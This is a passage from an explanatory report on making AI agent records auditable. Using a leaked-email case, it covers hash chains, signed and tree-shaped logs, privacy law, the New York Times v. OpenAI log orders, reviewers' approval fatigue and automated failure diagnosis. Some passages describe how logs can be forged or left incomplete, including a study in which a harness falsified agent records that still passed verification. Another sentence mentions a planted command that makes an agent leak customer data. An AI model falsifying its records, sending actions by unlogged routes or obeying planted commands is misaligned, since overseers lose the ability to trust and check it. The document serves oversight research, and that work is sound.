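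| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle | The log has no field for approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain | The log names the helper agent but not the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Can an auditor trust the record? | Level of protection against changes | Any administrator can edit the log |

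Action recoverability needs two measures, as the default trace of the email agent's run shows. The trace records all three tool calls, so its coverage is 100%. But suppose an auditor needs five details to reconstruct each call: the time, the tool, the arguments, the result and the person who requested it. The trace records only the time and the tool, or 40% of those details.

Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which scores are good enough, and offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds. A high score could also be misleading, because a log that covers 99% of an agent's actions is of little use to the customer if the missing 1% includes the email about her.

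### A rule that more logging cannot settle

Suppose the company has a rule that the agent may not email customer data without prior approval. The mail program labels every email that contains such data, and the log stores the label, the recipient, the full text and the time, but has no field for approval. The leaked email carries the label, so it needed approval, but an investigator can't tell from these fields whether the agent had approval or broke the rule.

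The agent complied with the rule if an employee approved the email and broke it if nobody did. The log would be exactly the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent complied.

Nian and colleagues prove in general that a record cannot show whether a rule was followed if the rule requires a field that is missing from every step that could have supplied it. They concede that this isn't a deep result, but it means that adding the one missing field could allow the company to reach a verdict, while logging a thousand more events per run without that field would not help.

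Emails without the label are an exception because they comply whether or not anybody approved them. The missing field prevents a verdict only on emails that contain customer data, but those are the emails the rule is meant to control.

The proof covers only structural rules, which software can check by comparing fields. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer would require judging what the text means. The label in this example hides that difficulty, because the log is useful only if the mail program recognises customer data correctly.

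Nian and colleagues measure policy checkability as the fraction of rules for which the record is enough to tell whether the rule was followed. Here is the calculation for five invented rules and the same log.

| Rule | Information needed | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| No email containing customer data without prior approval | Data label; approval | No |
| Nobody may approve an email they requested | Requester; approver | No |
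| No email to an address on the blocked list | Recipient; blocked list | Yes |
| No more than one customer record per request | Number of records returned | Yes |
| No emails between 8 pm and 7 am | Time sent | Yes |

The log can settle whether the agent followed three of the five rules, or 60%. If the company also recorded who requested each email, who approved it and when, the log could settle all five. But the measure gives every rule the same weight, so the company could instead raise its score to 80% by adding five trivial rules that the log already settles. The score also doesn't measure compliance, since it would still be 60% if the agent broke all three of the rules that the log can settle.

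People could still dispute an approval recorded only as "approved: yes". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends recording the approver's identity and authority, the information they saw, their decision, the time and any changes they made. Knowing what the approver saw is particularly useful because the agent might have changed the draft after it was approved.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

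Even a log with all the right fields is weak evidence if its keeper can change it without being detected. Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

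In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the text of that entry and the hash of the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the hash function, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

Suppose an administrator changes "400" to "1" in the log to hide that the helper agent fetched 400 customer records. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

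| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee requests a reply to a customer | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Helper fetches 400 customer records | a90b | 3f52 |
| 3 | Agent drafts the email | 52d7 | e816 |
| 4 | Agent sends the email | 0bf3 | 94ac |

Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find that entry 2's hash should now be 3f52 instead of a90b. If the administrator changes that hash too, entry 3's stored hash will no longer match, because it was computed using a90b. To hide the edit, the administrator has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

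*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording an event in a chained log took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a log of a million entries in under a minute, and the new chain would be internally consistent. The forgery can be detected only if someone else has a copy of an earlier hash. If the customer's lawyer had received the hash 0bf3 on the day of the email, the company could not later pass off a log ending in 94ac as the original.

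Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events in ten places. A plain chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. It also missed every fork, in which the keeper shows different people different continuations of the same log, because each version is internally consistent.

The researchers could detect all the forks once they published a hash for each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. If the company and its customers both trust a timestamping service, that service can hold the hashes instead.

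### Signatures

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. Software signs a hash with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who lacks the secret key can rebuild the chain but can't sign it.

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. Level 0 is no protection, level 1 is storage that only allows additions, level 2 is a hash chain, and level 3 is signed entries, which they say outsiders can verify without relying on the original system. That overstates the protection if the company under suspicion holds the secret key, because it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. The researchers also point out that signing a log after an incident cannot show that nobody changed it before it was signed.

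### Tree-shaped logs

Checking an old entry in a hash chain is slow because an auditor has to work through every later entry to connect it to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) solved this by arranging the entries in a tree. Software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the tree head.

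Suppose an auditor already holds the tree head of a log with 1,048,576 entries, which is 2^20. To prove that the disputed email is in the log, the company supplies the email's entry and 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the hash of its neighbour, combines that with the hash of the neighbouring pair, and continues up the tree. If the final result matches the tree head, the entry was in the log when the company issued that tree head.

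Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this proof. In Crosby and Wallach's full design, a proof may need up to twice as many hashes, because it must also connect the entry to the latest version of a growing log. For a log of 80 million events, their proof was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

The same tree can prove that today's log contains everything that was in last week's. An auditor who kept last week's tree head can therefore discover whether the company has rewritten the log since then, but only by asking for the proof. Crosby and Wallach emphasise that nobody can detect tampering in a log that is never examined, and their design depends on at least one honest auditor receiving the tree heads.

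### What an intact log can leave out

An outsider with an earlier hash can verify that the entries it covers have not changed. This doesn't prove that the software recorded every event, or that the entries were true when it wrote them. If the email agent sent a message by a route that the recording software doesn't cover, the log would omit the message and still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system.

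In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a hash chain protects against false entries. A harness is the program that carries out a model's tool calls, and it usually writes the record as well. The researchers made a coding agent's harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness also kept a hash chain over its record, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

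Harnesses can also leave things out by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but its saved record contained neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs. Across 365 unaltered records, the researchers' checks found only 33 that were potentially misleading, nearly all from SWE-agent. But a reader could not have told from a record whether it was one of the 33.

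Reading a record more carefully does not reliably reveal whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked three language models to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

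A second record was much more effective. The researchers kept their own ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented. Using rules fixed before these runs, the researchers caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

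These were short coding tasks in an environment the researchers controlled. A company would need someone independent to keep the second record. The model's provider could do this, since its stored copy of every call in these runs matched the researchers' ledger exactly.

### Comparing records from different systems

For an email agent, the mail system could supply a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Auditable Agents*, works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The paper first makes the claim specific enough to check. Before the agent sent each email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that named the recipient and the attachment.

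The agent, the mail gateway and the server that issues permissions each keep a log. All three logs match for one email, so that email complied with the policy. For another, the agent's log shows that an employee clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log shows no permission for that email. The click doesn't count as approval because it isn't linked to a permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email broke the policy, and the firm's claim about March is false.

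For other emails, the records are not enough to decide whether there was a violation. In one case, the server lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its files to new storage. The permission might have been in the missing part, so reporting a violation would be wrong. In another, the agent's signed and apparently intact log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person might have used the account.

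The firm's claim is therefore easier to disprove, because one well-documented exception is enough, than to support. To support it, the firm has to rule out unrecorded emails, and the agent's own log cannot do that even if it is signed.

Nian and colleagues' scale of protection doesn't account for who wrote an entry. If the email agent filled in its own approval field, an auditor could use the record to decide whether the company's rule was followed, but the only evidence of approval would be the agent's entry. A permission from a separate server is better evidence, though it doesn't show what the employee understood when approving the email.

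### Evidence that auditability is lacking and feasible

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from their own tools. Their scanner reported 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

These are security weaknesses rather than missing log fields, so they are only indirect evidence about auditability. Some may also be false alarms, since the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned a seventh project with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged access that the project intentionally gives its extensions.

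Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to assess the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

To show that better records are practical, Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers put together and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

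That is only six false alarms, but if the email agent ran 100,000 times a month and made three tool calls per run, the same rate would produce about 3,600 a month. Reviewing them is therefore a bigger obstacle than the delay. Aegis also records which program made a call but not the full delegation chain, so it might not identify the employee whose request led to the leak.

The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It slightly alters a model's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 21% to 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. In the email case, it might show that the helper agent wrote the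 offending sentence, but it couldn't show whether anyone approved the email. It works only if someone set it up before the model wrote the text.

Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent. Their results suggest that companies can build the separate parts at a reasonable cost, but not that an auditor could combine them to reach a reliable verdict on a real leak.

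### Records of how a model changed

Some disputes concern a model's history more than a single run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that later proves unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the model was in use, what instructions it had, and who approved its release. In many companies, that information is scattered across emails, configuration files and engineers' tools.

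Ojewale and colleagues propose a single trail that covers a model's training data, tests, release and later changes. It also records human decisions as separate events. For example, if a manager waives a safety requirement, the trail records the manager's name, the reason and any conditions. The researchers also wrote a small program that adds these events to a hash chain.

The researchers say that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail, but this is true only with outside help. The company could delete the last ten entries and still have a valid chain, or rebuild the whole chain from "GENESIS". The researchers do suggest stronger arrangements, including outside timestamping and a ledger run by a neutral party.

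Nian and colleagues regard this work as complementary to their own. A record of the model's history could show that the company approved a new version of the email agent, but not whether an employee approved a particular email. It suits the loan model better, because a refused applicant's complaint may depend on which version scored her and who set the cut-off.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail establishes the order of events but not what caused them. If complaints about the chatbot began a day after the bank changed its instructions, the trail would give investigators a good place to start, but they would still have to test whether the change caused the complaints.

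### Whether ordinary observability is enough

A sceptic could argue that companies can extend their existing observability tools instead of keeping a separate kind of record. A developer can add a span for approvals, store the text of each email and copy everything to protected storage. Nian and colleagues reply that a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against changes. But they are criticising what the tools usually record, rather than what they could record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes building audit records on top of OpenTelemetry, so a company could keep its existing tools and add what is missing.

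Clearly defined fields would also make the record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field found the right entry immediately. They compared their system with a very basic log, so the advantage over a good commercial tool would probably be smaller.

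A record used for debugging may also need different contents from one used as evidence. An engineer might want to read the model's stated reasoning, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their record because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and providers may forbid customers to log it. In contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record even the plans that an agent rejected.

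Ordinary observability is enough if the company only wants to find out which customer record supplied the leaked sentence. Its engineers can check a trace that includes the stored text, and they have no motive to deceive themselves. But if the customer says nobody approved the email and the company says somebody did, a trace the company wrote and could have edited won't settle the dispute. The company would have stronger evidence if approvals came from a system the agent couldn't write to, the mail gateway kept its own log, and somebody outside the company received a daily hash of the approvals and the log.

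## What recording costs in privacy, secrecy and storage

To settle the dispute over the leaked email, the company would want the draft, the customer records the helper agent fetched, the outside service's reply and the employee's request. If it keeps all of this for every run, it will soon have a second copy of much of its customer database and a record of what its staff asked for and when. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence. They don't include it in their five conditions for an audit, so a system could meet all five and still break privacy law.

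### Personal data in a trace

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit what a company may log. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the company's stated purpose. Storage limitation lets the company keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

Neither principle bans logging. The company can easily justify recording who approved an email, but it would find it harder to justify keeping 400 customer records that the helper agent fetched by mistake, even though an investigator would want to see them.

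The law requires a company to define its purpose when it collects the data, but logs are often most useful for questions that nobody anticipated. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems but no maximum, and the GDPR gives no specific time limit, so each company has to choose a period and justify it. Customers can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, which would let the company keep the run that produced the disputed email, but probably not every other run that month.

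Employees have reason to worry too. If the log records when a draft appeared and when somebody approved it, an auditor can check whether the review was genuine, but a manager could also use those times to rank staff by speed. Under the GDPR, a company that collected the data for security can't simply reuse it for performance reviews.

### The ChatGPT logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

Once a log exists, people other than its keeper may be able to use it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

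Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had chosen deletion and that many privacy laws gave them that choice. By May it still had not said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. In her *Order*, Wang (2025) then told OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

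OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand to retain user data an overreach. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their inputs or outputs. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still held some of the data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

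The exemption for zero data retention shows how well a company can protect text by never storing it. But if the email agent ran under a zero-retention agreement, the provider would have no copy of the model's calls to compare with the company's own log.

The publishers also obtained logs that OpenAI had kept. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to hand over 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations involving the publishers. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that Wang had adequately protected users by limiting the sample, relying on de-identification and keeping a protective order. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*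 (2026) explains that he gave the chats weaker protection than secretly recorded phone calls because users had disclosed them voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

The parties then disputed whether de-identification had damaged the evidence. In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports their claim that about 19 billion automatic redactions had left the 20 million chats almost unusable. That averages about 950 redactions per chat. According to filings described in Particle.news'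 *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the redactions obscured the names of news outlets and reporters, which are obvious search terms for a publisher. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

The logs also helped OpenAI. *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI also said the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. The court had not yet decided the main copyright questions in early November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case.

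A company can't assume that only its critics will benefit from a log, or that it will decide who reads the log. The users had no part in the dispute, yet a court weighed their privacy against other people's need for evidence. The company with the email agent could face the same problem if one customer sued and her lawyers asked for other customers' emails to show a pattern.

### Recording text only with consent

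PegasusAI Studio, a website where scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared computers, keeps traces containing the text of prompts, replies and tool arguments only for users who have opted in (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, *Pegasus AI Studio*, 2026). It always collects metrics, such as the number of tokens each user's agent uses and how long its tool calls take.

An introductory tour asks users to make this choice without preselecting an answer, and they can change it later. If the software can't read the setting, it assumes the user has refused. Every span carries a label showing whether the user consented. The program that collects the traces removes the text from any trace without that label, which protects a user whose agent is still running with an old setting.

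Studio also keeps a short history of each failed computation, without any of the user's text. It records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they ran the computation again and how the rerun ended. Administrators can therefore see how often the agent's help precedes a successful run, but they need the conversations to learn why its other suggestions failed.

Even when a user refuses consent, the scheduling system still records which user each job belongs to, because the agent submits jobs under the user's identity. An investigator could establish that an agent submitted a harmful job for a particular scientist, but might not see the prompt that led to it.

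Studio's users so far are mainly its developers and collaborators who know the underlying software. Thareja and colleagues don't report how many opted in, so it is unclear whether a facility with ordinary users would get enough traces to learn from. Users who opt in may also differ from those who refuse, and anyone planning to misuse an agent has a good reason to refuse.

The design would work less well for the email agent. An employee could agree to have her own requests recorded, but she could not consent for the customers whose details the agent retrieves. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because refusing may seem risky. The company would probably need another legal basis for its traces, and it should still keep as little text as it can.

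### Logs as a target

A customer database can restrict each employee to the records she needs. When an agent retrieves a record, the trace may copy it into a store that every engineer can search. An attacker who breaks into that store gets the data without having to get past the database's permissions.

Traces can also contain passwords and keys, because a program often has to send one when it calls a tool. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database of the AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys.

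Software can remove keys before it stores or forwards text. PegasusAI Studio removes bearer tokens, which give access to whoever holds them, before a prompt reaches a model. Such filters usually look for known patterns, so they may miss a password that an employee types in an ordinary sentence. Keys that expire after a few minutes add a second protection, because a thief who finds one in last month's log can't use it.

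The company should also stop the email agent from reading its own old traces. Otherwise, a command planted in an outside service's reply could make the agent search the traces and send one customer's details to another.

### Trade secrets

The email agent's trace includes the company's standing rules, which might specify the largest discount the agent may offer to keep a customer. Competitors and the customer would like to know that figure.

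Even a plain table of the loan model's inputs and scores can reveal its formula. Suppose the model multiplies income, card debt and late payments by three fixed weights and adds a constant. A competitor with four sufficiently different rows from the log could work out the weights and the constant with school algebra. A more complicated model would take many more rows, but the lender's full log might contain enough to train a close imitation.

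EU and American law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lender that published its logs could lose that protection. It can instead show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts have similar arrangements. For example, OpenAI's October brief in the newspaper case has a public version with passages removed and a full version under seal.

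A company also has an incentive to call embarrassing records secret, so someone else should decide which secrecy claims are justified, as the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### What being watched does to experts

Recording can also make people worse at their work, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). The paper builds on Onora O'Neill's claim in her Reith Lectures that people who have to account for themselves in public will invent acceptable reasons and hide their real ones. Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse, because experts may stop acting on reasons they can't explain to outsiders.

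Experts often rely on skills and distinctions that non-experts lack. Nguyen argues that if experts have to justify each decision to the public, they will feel pressure to make only decisions the public can understand. Nguyen makes a related point about communities whose members share an understanding that is hard to explain to outsiders. In both cases, transparency exposes bias and corruption but also discourages people from using what they know. Nguyen sees no neat solution and does not propose giving up transparency.

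A loan officer in a fishing town might overrule a model's low score because she knows the applicant's income always falls in winter. But if she has to give a reason that satisfies a head office with no experience of fishing, she may find it easier to let the refusal stand.

One reply is that the lender can log the officer's decision to overrule the model without requiring her to justify it to outsiders. Another experienced officer can review a sample of her cases. The lender can later check how many of the borrowers she approved repaid their loans, which would show whether her judgement is good or she is mistaking prejudice for experience.

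The reply counters the demand for public reasons, but it doesn't remove the pressure of being watched. If managers count how often each officer overrules the model, cautious officers will overrule it less often. The lender can reduce this pressure by judging officers on how their loans turn out, though that takes years.

### How fast a log grows

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software normally resends the earlier conversation at every step. A log that stores the full context of each call therefore stores much of the same text many times.

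Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 40 steps per run and 32 kB of context per step. If the software stores the full context at every step, the log grows by 10,000 × 40 × 32 kB, or 12.8 GB, a day. If it stores the full context only at the first step of each run and then just the changes, at 2 kB per step, each run takes 32 + 39 × 2 = 110 kB and the log grows by 1.1 GB a day.

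Storing only the changes saves space but makes investigations harder. To see what the model received at step 30, an engineer has to start with the first context and apply 29 changes in order. If one change is missing or damaged, every later context in that run is uncertain. The software must also record deletions, because many agents shorten old parts of a long conversation to make room. A log that stored only additions would include text that the model no longer received.

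Other ways of saving space lose different things:

| Method | What the company loses |
|---|---|
| Compressing the full text | Nothing but some computing time |
| Storing a link to each customer record | The record as it was that day, if somebody edits it later |
| Storing token counts without text | Everything the agent read or wrote |
| Keeping a sample of runs | Most of the individual runs that a customer might ask about |

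The cost of storage is often a weak reason for keeping less. Six months of the full log takes up about 2,300 GB, which would cost about $47 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Software that makes every word searchable costs more, and so do the people who read the results. A provider with a thousand times as many runs would have a much larger bill. But for a company of this size, privacy and security are better reasons for deleting text.

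### What a smaller record leaves unanswered

A company can keep less text, make it less revealing or let fewer people read it. Each option affects what the company could later find out about the leaked email.

| Measure | What the company can still establish | What it may be unable to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting names and numbers before storage | The agent sent somebody's account number | Whose number it was |
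| Keeping only a summary and a hash of each text | Whether an email that the recipient produces matches the one sent | Which customer record supplied the sentence |
| Letting only a few people read the text | Everything in the log | Nothing, but the recipient can't check the findings herself |
| Deleting the text after 30 days | Everything in the log, for 30 days | What the email said, if the complaint comes later and nobody else has a copy |

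Redaction loses less information if the software replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "customer 17". An investigator can then match a person in the email to a record the helper agent fetched, without learning who the person is. The GDPR still treats such data as personal if the company can link the label back to the person.

Redaction can also make it impossible to tell whether an email was allowed. If the software removes the recipient's address, nobody can later compare it with the company's list of blocked addresses. The software could check the address first and store only the result, but an auditor would then have to trust that result.

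A summary can leave out important details. A model might summarise the leaked email as "reply about a late delivery" and omit the account details because they had nothing to do with the delivery. The hash can't restore them, and it may not keep them secret either. A nine-digit account number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes to find a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that number secret.

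Such hashes can also let the company delete a customer's text and still detect tampering with its records. If the hash chain covers the hash of each email instead of the email itself, erasing the email doesn't break the chain.

Restricting access preserves the most evidence, but the text still exists, so someone could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over. The protection also depends on whom the company lets in. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

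Short retention keeps deleted text from both thieves and courts, but it also prevents the company from rerunning the agent with the same context to test what caused the leak. A complaint should therefore immediately stop the deletion of the run it concerns. If the complaint waits in a shared inbox for a week, a run that was 25 days old when the complaint arrived will be deleted before anybody looks for it.

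## Finding errors and their causes in the record

Even if the company has kept a complete record of the run that leaked the customer's details, including the text, somebody still has to find the mistake in it. An employee may already have had one chance to catch the mistake, when the agent showed her the draft and asked her to approve it.

### How carefully people check an agent's work

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks users for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

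A high approval rate could come from careful review, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, showed them one request with a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

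Anthropic published these figures to promote a feature that lets software approve or block commands instead, and it says the software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on practice projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real code. But people can miss errors even when their only task is to find them, as readers did when they searched for altered records in the study by Dai and colleagues.

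Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some may just have preferred another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a single important question than about fifty mostly unimportant ones. The company with the email agent might get better reviews of the agent's drafts if it asked for approval only when a draft contains customer data.

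Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

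That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors they catch. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also come mostly from programmers, who can often undo a bad change, whereas an employee who interrupts the email agent after it has sent an email is too late to stop that email.

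### Software that looks for the faulty step

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took an average of 20 to 24 minutes to mark where each failed run went wrong. At that speed, one full-time reader could review about 430 runs a month, while the email agent produces 100,000.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. Their test, Who&When, uses failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers gave the models each log whole, one step at a time, or repeatedly split in half. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the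 responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces containing 841 errors and gave models the harder task of identifying both the location and the type of each error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 11%.

These models are now old, but a newer model did not do much better when given the whole trace. In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 on the same traces for *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. Of the errors it reported, 14.6% matched the labels on research tasks and 1.4% on programming tasks, which have longer traces. These figures rose to 61.6% and 63.8% when the researchers had the same model judge each span separately and then the run as a whole. The researchers work for Deepchecks and were testing their own product, and their measure doesn't penalise a method for missing errors.

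AgentRx also divides the job into smaller parts. It generates checks from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far, then applies them to each step. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, a check can count the shirts in the tool's reply. A model then uses the list of failed checks to identify the first error from which the agent didn't recover. Barke and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs.

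| Type of run | Median steps | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier tests | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The method helped most in retail, where the agent had a written policy to check against. In the longer runs, even the best version identified the wrong step more often than the right one.

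Larger models alone may not solve the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that every directly prompted model had low step accuracy on Who&When, and that accuracy did not improve consistently with model size.

### Tests that give away the answer

A method can score highly at locating errors because of a quirk in the test. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the error, without reading the run, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. This works because many agents fail by giving up too early, and those failures are usually labeled at the end of the run.

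Naagarajan and Streif then replayed 596 failures by customer service agents. They could confirm a step that made the right outcome impossible in only 66 of them, and the last-step rule did little better than chance on failures of this kind. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the job when it stopped, so there is no good answer to which step ruined the run.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a different quirk in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the 2025 test. The creators of Who&When Pro made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). In one group of 311 runs, a simple program that scored the words of each step separately found every inserted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. The program couldn't compare a claim with earlier steps, so it must have detected the errors from something about how they were written.

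Another test that Xu and Gao examined mixes inserted errors with ones agents made on their own. A similar program found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A company buying a diagnosis tool should therefore ask how well it does on natural errors.

### Testing whether a diagnosis works

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) avoid labels by testing each diagnosis. They collected 62 failed runs in which agents handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. Given a whole run and told that it failed, a model chooses a step and writes one replacement action. Software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, and does the same with the agent's original action as a control.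 The score is the difference between the two success rates.

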